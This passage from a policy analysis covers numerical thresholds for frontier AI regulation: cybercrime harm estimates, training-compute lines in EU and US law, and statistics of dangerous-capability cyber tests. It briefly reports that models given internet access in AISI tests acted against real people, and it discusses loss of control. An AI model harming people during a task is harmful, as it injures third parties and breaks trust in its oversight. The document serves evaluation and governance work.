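5. Ask experts how the indicators affect the parameters. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a given step if it had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers. A computer draws a value for each parameter from the range the experts gave, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible damage with probabilities attached.

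Suppose ten criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 10%, the expected harm becomes $40 million, so AI has added $30 million.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the parameters for one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The estimates of quantities also varied more when the imagined AI could solve harder tasks. One expert apparently ignored the estimate for a world without AI and gave a figure a third as large.

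The team also had a language model play the part of five experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. A developer that could choose between the two panels could easily lower its reported risk.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them because numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who argue over whether a risk is "significant" may never discover that they agree about the attackers' skills but disagree about how many attackers there are.

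Incomplete coverage is another difficulty with such a floor. The cap would apply to all the harm a model adds, but Murray and colleagues could not produce a total because they had to give up breadth to get scenarios detailed enough to estimate. They also expect their method to understate rare, extremely costly outcomes. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised the same concern, that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk. A sound lower bound above the cap would show that a model fails, but one below the cap can't show that a developer complies, because the omitted scenarios could bring the total above the cap.

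### The price of AI-assisted cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues used a simplified version of the method to ask how much damage a leading model would add if anyone could use it. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage from a success. Their baseline, a world without AI, has $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage. This comes from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

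Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, or $80 billion in total. They then suppose that a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview leads to 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these succeed. That adds 16 million × 12% × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. Across all ten types, the added damage is about $67.9 billion a year.

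They compare this with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53. To stay below it, the developer would have to cut criminals' effective use of the model to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what public access allows. This looks like the auditable floor that AI regulation lacks, because it has a unit and gives safeguards a measurable target.

Most of the inputs are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the number of attempts, success rate and damage for each of the ten attack types so that the total came to $500 billion. They have no source for how much AI increases the number of attempts, or for how well access controls keep criminals out. The table shows how their result changes when one assumption changes.

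| Assumption | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate, public access | $67.9 billion |
| Baseline damage of $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Baseline damage of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| Model never completes the simulated network attack | $49.9 billion |
| Better defenses cancel 75% of the added harm from simpler attacks | $30.7 billion |
| Access for vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |

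Public access exceeds the $1 billion limit in every case, but that limit is only 0.2% of the baseline. If AI brought 0.3% more phishing attempts instead of 20%, and the other increases shrank in proportion, the total would still reach the limit. Almost any model that criminals find useful would therefore fail.

The model's measured ability hardly affects the estimate. A model that never completes the simulated network attack still adds $49.9 billion in expected harm, because most of the total comes from an assumed rise in phishing and other simple crimes. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged fewer than two of the attack's 32 steps. The same arithmetic would put its expected harm at about fifty times the limit, unless someone also lowered the other assumptions.

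The guesses matter most for release to vetted customers, the case where regulators and developers would most want an answer. The $0.32 billion estimate depends on vetting cutting exposure to 0.1% of the public level for the least skilled attackers and 9% for the most skilled. If the true percentages were a little over three times as high, the release would fail the floor.

Anterola and colleagues' estimate has errors in both directions. For attacks on large companies' networks, they took a 60% success rate from the simulated attack, but multiplying the chances of the separate steps gives 8.4%. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion. However, they apply the higher success rates only to new attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, that alone would add $16 billion.

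A regulator could not use crime statistics to tell afterwards whether a model had added $1 billion in harm, because the interval around the baseline is $900 billion wide.

### A yearly total and a single disaster

SB 53 concerns single incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and does not set a yearly limit of $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as an order of magnitude, but the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. A hundred thousand phishing losses of $10,000 add up to $1 billion, though none comes close to meeting the legal definition. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of a $500 billion catastrophe, which is just what the law is meant to prevent, has an expected cost of only $500 million and would fall within a yearly cap of $1 billion.

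Only two of the ten attack types in the cybercrime calculation average more than $1 billion of damage per successful attack. These two, disruption of critical infrastructure and compromise on a national scale, together contribute about $10 million of the $67.9 billion. On the same assumptions, public access to the model would add about one successful attack of either type every 380 years.

A floor that suited the law's purpose would limit that frequency, as the aviation rule does. But the 380-year figure depends on success rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, which Anterola and colleagues chose without evidence. If the true rates were ten times higher, the figure would be 38 years. The yearly total is less sensitive to any one guess, mostly because it counts so many ordinary crimes.

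### Harms without a record

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and got no usable floor. For cybercrime they could at least start from surveys of victims and breach reports. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that no data exist for the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. Experts can still estimate what a hypothetical attacker might achieve, but there are no outcomes to correct their estimates.

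The absence of attacks sets only a loose upper limit on how common they can be. Thirty years without an attack is compatible with a yearly chance of almost 10%, far above the one-in-a-million risks that other industries regulate.

Anterola and colleagues also found no test that could replace the missing record. They wanted one that still distinguishes between the best models, that several companies accept, and that covers the whole course of an attack. Some existing tests meet one or two of these conditions, but none meets all three. Anterola and colleagues could only describe what a future floor would require, including expert estimates that nobody has yet collected.

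No AI system has escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so there is no record of such events. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the lack of relevant historical data hinders any estimate. The third step of the six-step method is also hard to apply, because a world without AI has no rogue AI systems and therefore no earlier rate to adjust. Anterola and colleagues judged harm estimates infeasible for AI that automates AI research, which could make loss of control more likely, and proposed a trigger based on the pace of progress instead.

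Incident databases do record smaller harms, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes AI risks as turning into recurring real-world harms in those databases. These records could improve estimates for common crimes, although Jackson and colleagues point out that it is often hard to tell how much AI contributed to an incident. The records help much less with catastrophes, because the databases contain none.

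### Using the estimate without relying on it

A regulator might be able to enforce a cap on expected harm even if nobody can estimate the harm precisely, because two parties only have to agree on whether a model exceeds the cap. If the cap is $1 billion and their estimates are $14 billion and $136 billion, the estimates differ almost tenfold, but both are over the cap.

A legislator could also prescribe the inputs, as bank regulators do with standard risk weights. That would make the floor auditable, but auditors would check only the arithmetic, and a bad assumption about phishing would apply to every developer. AI has no agreed measure of expected harm, as the sceptic says, but a law could create one. Whether such a floor would reduce harm depends on how good the inputs are.

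If developers supply the inputs themselves, they have the same incentive to underestimate risk as banks that use internal models. Koessler and colleagues warn that a cap could encourage artificially low estimates with "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators make their own estimates, or that companies split a scenario into separate events and give each to different assessors, so that no assessor estimates the overall risk.

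They still want companies to set limits on risk, and see regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide what level is acceptable. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to declare a risk acceptable after seeing the estimate. A common unit also helps companies compare risks, so that they don't spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using limits on risk to help set capability thresholds, which are triggers based on what a model can do in tests. Companies would rely mainly on these thresholds, because test results are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. An estimate above the limit might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but it would not by itself determine whether the model is released. The cap on expected harm would thus also be a trigger, and the floor would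 have to come from the safeguards that the capability thresholds require.

They would give the estimates more weight if the estimates became more reliable, and for cybercrime that reliability can be tested. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before controlled trials that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks, then compare them with the results. Crime data can also test the larger predictions. A rise of $1 billion would be too small to detect given the uncertainty, but if a risk model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appeared, the model would need to be revised.

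## Training compute thresholds

Legislators who set numerical thresholds for frontier AI have mostly based them on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can calculate it before training starts, without predicting how many criminals will use the model.

### How to count the operations

Training runs text through a language model, token by token, and adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, to improve its predictions. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Therefore

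training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 line in the EU's AI Act but only about an eighth of the 10^26 in California's SB 53. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would take 9.6 × 10^24 operations and stay below both. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then the formula includes only those.)

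Outsiders can make a second estimate from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that speed, the example would need about 6,300 of these chips for ten weeks. In practice it would need more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how many the developer used, and for how long, without seeing the model.

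The two estimates won't match exactly, because there is no standard method for making them. Heim and Koessler think the details don't matter much, because the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a model far from a threshold, but the example model exceeds the EU's threshold by only 20%.

The choice of which operations to count matters more. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge and varied body of text. Developers then improve the model with further training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples. The EU counts all of this, plus the compute used to generate artificial training data, and SB 53 also counts later training. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, or about 14%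 in the largest case they cite. But an extra 14% would put a model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pretraining just above the EU line, while counting only pretraining would leave it below.

### The legal lines in December 2026

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A model below the threshold isn't necessarily exempt, because the Commission can also designate smaller models directly, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out.

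Three US states have set a higher threshold, but only California's law already applies. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* says enforcement in New York starts on January 1, 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but many of its duties don't begin until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Line (operations) | What crossing it sets off | Status in December 2026 |
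|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public reports and incident reports, with further duties for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Duties similar to California's | Enforceable from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |

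New York changed the threshold in its RAISE Act before the law took effect. The original version applied to models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition.

The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

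### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an "initial filter", an easy way to find the models that need a closer look. Compute is measurable, and developers can estimate it while they are still planning a model. Dangerous skills can't be tested until the model exists, and the number of users is unknown until after release. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts university researchers and small companies.

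Training compute is also somewhat related to danger. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. For a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute to avoid regulation will usually get a weaker model, so the threshold is fairly hard to game.

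Specific skills improve less smoothly with compute than prediction errors do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Versions trained with little compute could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. A regulator who knows a model's compute can therefore guess its general ability, but not whether it has a specific skill such as planning a cyberattack.

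A rough guess may be enough for a compute threshold that serves only as a filter, with regulators testing every model above it and imposing restrictions based only on the results. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without such a filter, every startup would have to run expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no serious danger.

### Capability that the count misses

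*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from the AI company Cohere, draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led the company's research lab. It criticizes using compute to judge capability and capability to judge risk. Better data and designs can make a model more capable without extra compute, and its risk also depends on where people use it and what its developer has done to make it safe.

Cohere offers examples of small models that outperform much larger ones. One is the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which beat Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters. Comparing parameters alone overstates the gain, because training compute also depends on the amount of data. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Llama 3 had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute, which is still a large gain from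 better methods.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU threshold. The estimates are a few years old, and the pace may have changed.

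In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities for a fraction of the compute. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original act addressed this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. California's definition of a frontier model, which New York then adopted, has no separate threshold for distilled models.

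Developers also gain a lot of capability after pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite 2023 estimates that these gains can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Newer evidence is consistent with this but doesn't update the multiple. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had spent more than 10% as much on the later training of its V3.2 model as on pretraining. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) likewise observes that frontier developers have trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier ones. Counting the later training, as the EU and California do, only partly solves the problem, because a developer that adds 10% more compute and gets the benefit of five times as much still raises the count by only 10%.

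Training compute thresholds don't count the compute used to run a model after it is trained. A model's training compute is the same whether a user pays for a minute of reasoning or for ten hours. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model that gave better answers when it had more time to reason. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* judged that o1 would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, a California bill aimed at the next generation of frontier models, which the governor had just vetoed. The compute used to run models is also large. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that 60% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes to uses other than training the models that companies release, including running models and experiments.

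Hyperdimensional also warns about training spread over several data centers. If a developer splits 10^26 operations evenly among four sites, each site performs only 2.5 × 10^25. The developer is still over California's threshold in total, but a rule that made each data center report its largest customers might miss the run. Transformer replies that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie about the model when there is a good chance of getting caught. That seems right for the best-known developers, whose staff, investors and suppliers would all know about a large training run, but it is less reassuring about a developer that regulators haven't heard of.

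### How many models cross the line

Cohere complained in 2024 that no existing model was likely to reach the legal compute thresholds, but critics now say the EU's threshold covers too many models.

Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have crossed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165. For 10^26, the 90% interval is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. They projected the world's AI compute, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year, and estimated how much of it would go to training. They divided that amount among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

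The forecast includes some models that companies may never offer in Europe and leaves out modified versions that might need separate treatment, so it is not a count of the models the EU will regulate. The underlying database lists only notable models, so the medians are probably too low.

Current counts are too poor to test the forecast. Kumar and Manning put the number of models above 10^25 at about 30 in April 2025. Steady growth from there to their median forecast would have given about 50 by May 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports more than 30 for that month, attributed to Epoch AI, but Tech Jacks Solutions had given only 12 for April. These figures can hardly both be right, and 12 is well below the total from a year earlier. Many developers don't publish their parameter or token counts, so outsiders must estimate whether a model is above the threshold. A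 regulator with access to developers' records could count much more accurately.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs at about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, which places it well below the frontier. Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to the proposal.

Legislators could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay roughly constant. If the largest run is now about 10^27 operations, that threshold would be 10^26, the same as California's.

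But a relative threshold would release models from scrutiny without any evidence that they had become safer. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold will rise from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 operations in two years. A new model trained with 10^27 operations would then fall below it, although an equally capable model had been at the frontier two years before. Developers would also have trouble predicting their duties, which would depend on how much compute their rivals had used. Better algorithms, meanwhile, are a reason to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler see arguments for moving it in either direction, and suggest raising it if models near it prove to pose little risk.

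### Compute decides whom to examine

The global minimum tax applies to companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million and sets a 15% floor on their tax rate. Training compute thresholds are like the revenue threshold because they determine what the rules cover, not whether a developer has done enough to meet them. AI law has no counterpart to the 15% floor.

Suppose two companies each train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. One monitors how customers use its model and blocks requests for help with weapons, while the other publishes the weights. Both models cross the same legal thresholds, but the second could do far more harm. Amodei similarly argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

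An auditor who confirms the training compute figure of 1.2 × 10^26 establishes only that the law covers both companies. No amount of compute would show that a company is safe enough, and a company can greatly improve its safeguards without changing that figure.

### Capping compute

A law could also forbid training runs above a certain size, such as 10^27 operations. Auditors could check this cap with the same methods as a trigger, and it would reduce danger if larger runs produce more dangerous models. But it would limit what companies may develop without setting a minimum standard for how they protect it. A company could still release a dangerous model with no safeguards if it stayed under the cap, and even excellent safeguards would not allow a company to exceed it. Progress in algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, a run of 10^27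 operations in three years would achieve what takes 1.6 × 10^28 today.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) proposes something closer to a capital ratio. One of its options for slowing the development of dangerous capabilities would require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses. For example, at least 70% might have to go to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

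These shares have a unit, and auditors with enough access inside the company could check them. Companies and auditors could still disagree about what counts as safety research, since work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too. Lifland and colleagues would avoid this problem by requiring the company to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, so a company that used the share to build a better product would be giving its work to competitors.

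Even so, a company could meet the 25% minimum with research that isn't useful. A bank's capital absorbs losses whatever caused them, but compute spent on safety research protects people only if the research succeeds and developers use it. A company could likewise meet the 70% share by selling access to a model with poor safeguards. Lifland and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies. They would prefer to cap risk directly, for instance at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, but that would again require an estimate that two assessors could agree on.

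### Revenue and research spending

The three state laws also use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Companies already calculate this figure and auditors check it, so it is easier to verify than training compute.

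Revenue is also less closely tied to danger. A laboratory funded by investors could train one of the world's most capable models while its revenue stayed below $500 million, while a conglomerate with large sales in other industries would exceed the limit with its first frontier model. Because the laws use the previous year's revenue, a company that grew from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

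In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a federal law that would combine all three measures. It would apply to models above 10^25 operations from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with no customers. However, ordinary accounts needn't separate AI revenue from other revenue. A company that adds an AI assistant to its office software would have to decide how much of the subscription price to count as AI revenue, and it would have a reason to choose a low figure.

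The compute cost condition in New York's original act has the advantage of adjusting without a new law. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the amount of compute needed to meet the condition rises. But two companies can spend different amounts on the same training run, for example if one owns its chips and the other rents them.

Sacks fears that a bill drafted by Anthropic will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A threshold based on compute alone might well do that, since training runs of 10^25 operations will keep getting cheaper. If the final bill kept the June proposal's revenue and spending conditions, it would exempt most startups however much compute they used.

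## Results of dangerous-capability tests

Training compute can at best show which models are worth examining. The examination is usually a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. A regulator could test how dangerous a model would be without safeguards and require safeguards above a certain result, which would make that result a trigger. It could also test the safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks, and require a minimum strength, which would be a floor.

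In 2026, OpenAI tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of one model, Astra. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In August, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model had done so well in early tests that the company could not rule out this level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded after further tests that Astra had reached it, and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the protections. The capability tests established that Astra needed strong safeguards but could not establish whether it had them, and OpenAI had no common minimum for judging that.

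### A trigger for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber trigger on a test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. The test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A model sets off the trigger if it completes the whole attack within 100 million tokens at a rate distinguishable from zero.

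No model had completed the 32-step attack before 2026. Anterola and colleagues therefore set the threshold at a single success, because they would have had to justify a specific rate such as 5%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 steps on average but never finished. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10.

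These results had different consequences under the two companies' policies. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability, added safeguards and started a program of access for vetted customers. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so the stronger result for Mythos Preview created no obligations under it. The proposed trigger would have applied to both models.

The table gives the main results, with the range of true success rates compatible with each one (a 95% confidence interval).

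| Model | Complete attacks | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Mythos Preview has two rows because AISI tested two versions of it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the 6 of 10 came from a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model). The difference between 3 and 6 could be chance, since by a standard test two equally good versions would differ at least this much about 37% of the time. But the newer version also solved a second simulated network that the first had failed to complete, so it probably was better. A rule that named only "Mythos Preview" would not specify which version the developer had to test.

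Later results include models from other companies. The Decoder counted four models with private weights that had completed the attack, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it once. One success meets the trigger, so Kimi K3 would need the same enhanced safeguards as Mythos Preview. But in another test, NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 never hijacked a target in 41 tries at developing exploits, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

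### What ten attempts can establish

Ten failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model with a true success rate of 31% would fail every attempt in about one in 40 sets of ten attempts, which is why the table gives 31% as the upper limit for Opus 4.6. Anterola and colleagues list its success rate as below 5%, but ten attempts are too few to establish that. They also list ten attempts for GPT-5.3 Codex, which had no successes either, but AISI ran only five of those with the full 100 million tokens. Zero successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate of 52%.

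To keep a single lucky result from deciding the verdict, the trigger applies only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. But with the type of interval used, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. It is 0.25% with 1 success in 10 and 0.0025% with 1 in 1,000. One lucky result can therefore still decide the verdict.

If a model's true success rate is 5%, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts 40% of the time. Two competent testers who each make ten attempts will therefore reach opposite verdicts in 48% of cases. The verdict also depends on the number of attempts. At a true rate of 1%, ten attempts set off the trigger 10% of the time and 100 attempts set it off 63% of the time. A developer that could choose the number would therefore make as few attempts as possible, but Anterola and colleagues require testers to fix the number in advance.

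Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model doesn't complete a 32-step attack by guessing, so even one success shows that it has the ability, at least on that network. A regulator could accept any success as proof of the ability and demand much more evidence before exempting a model. To be 95% confident that a model's true success rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success, because a model with a rate of exactly 1% would fail 299 times in a row only 5% of the time.

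A frontier developer can easily afford such a test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the price of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so 300 attempts would cost about $25,500. A 1% success rate is worth ruling out because attackers can try again. At that rate, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, although on a real network the failures might alert the defenders.

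OpenAI applied a looser version of this approach to Astra, acting because it could not rule out the Critical level. It had likewise treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology without "definitive evidence". This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but without a numerical threshold, the developer also decides when it has ruled out the danger.

Few AI tests meet modest statistical standards. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

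### Why the conditions belong in the rule

More tokens let a model try more approaches. Anterola and colleagues cite research in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion. If a trigger doesn't specify a token budget, a developer could end each attempt early and report a failure.

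The same token budget costs attackers different amounts with different models. AISI estimated that an attempt that cost $85 with Claude Opus cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model whose weights anyone can download. An attacker could make 71 attempts with a model that cheap for the price of one with Opus. If each of those attempts had a 1% chance of success, the attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

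Results also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model run commands, read the output and keep notes. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, the best published result on the full set was about 20%. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5, using its own harness and only some of the tasks. The two results differ in model, harness and tasks, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed to the gap.

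Testers also vary in elicitation, the effort they make to bring out a model's best performance. AISI acknowledges it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tailor its setup to them. In its tests of shorter tasks, it deliberately limits every model to a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time.

Fixing the test conditions for a trigger lets two testers get the same result, but attackers will keep improving their harnesses, so a test with a 2026 harness will increasingly understate what they can do. If testers use the best methods they can find, the result depends on how good the testers are. A regulator could publish a standard harness and budget, update both every year, and also count any success with a better harness. Two testers who used only the standard setup would then run the same test, and a developer would gain nothing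 from an outdated harness.

Even expert testers struggle to keep conditions constant. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start in a later AISI test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a larger change in test conditions. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests because real attackers have it. In a small number of runs, models used that access to act against real people, so AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened the controls. The change was clearly necessary, but results from before and after it may not be comparable.

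### When every model passes

The Last Ones was a demanding test for about half a year. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

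AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so this isn't evidence that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a well-guarded company. The results show how fast a test can become saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

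A saturated test can still serve as a simple trigger. A model that completes The Last Ones every time has still crossed the threshold, and the test remains useful for weaker models such as Kimi K3. But once every frontier model has crossed it, the test doesn't show when the leading developers need even stronger protections. Anterola and colleagues anticipated this and proposed a series of three triggers: completing a multi-step attack on a weak network, finding software flaws without help, and breaking into well-protected systems without help. In July they judged that AI had reached the second trigger for open-source software but had not reached the third. Less than five months later, Astra was much of the way to the third.

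Testers can replace a saturated test, but a law then has to specify which edition counts. OpenAI had the ExploitBench test rebuilt using flaws from the previous three months because the original no longer separated the best models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version. A trigger at 50% would have applied to Astra under the original edition but not under the new one.

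Tests with graded levels stay useful for longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of tasks on real software and hardware in which Astra solved 63% at the easy level, 30% at the medium level, 39% at the hard level and none at the top level. These scores leave room for improvement at every level. But Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, which shows that the levels don't match what is difficult for AI. A regulator who set the trigger at "hard" would therefore not necessarily have chosen a stricter line than "medium".

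### A trigger for the pace of progress

AI that speeds up AI research has no single kind of attack to simulate, so Anterola and colleagues propose to measure how fast a company's models improve. Their trigger applies when the models improve at least five times as fast as the earlier trend over at least three months. They measure improvement with Epoch AI's index, which combines scores on many benchmarks.

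On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. Anterola and colleagues estimated the trend from two older Claude models, which were released 357 days apart and scored 122 and 138.

Mythos Preview: (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.58 points a year

Trend: (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.36 points a year

Dividing the two gives 2.66 times the trend, so Mythos Preview did not set off the trigger. The scores are slightly imprecise, but an error of one point in each could only move the ratio to between 2.1 and 3.4. The trend is less certain because it depends on just two models.

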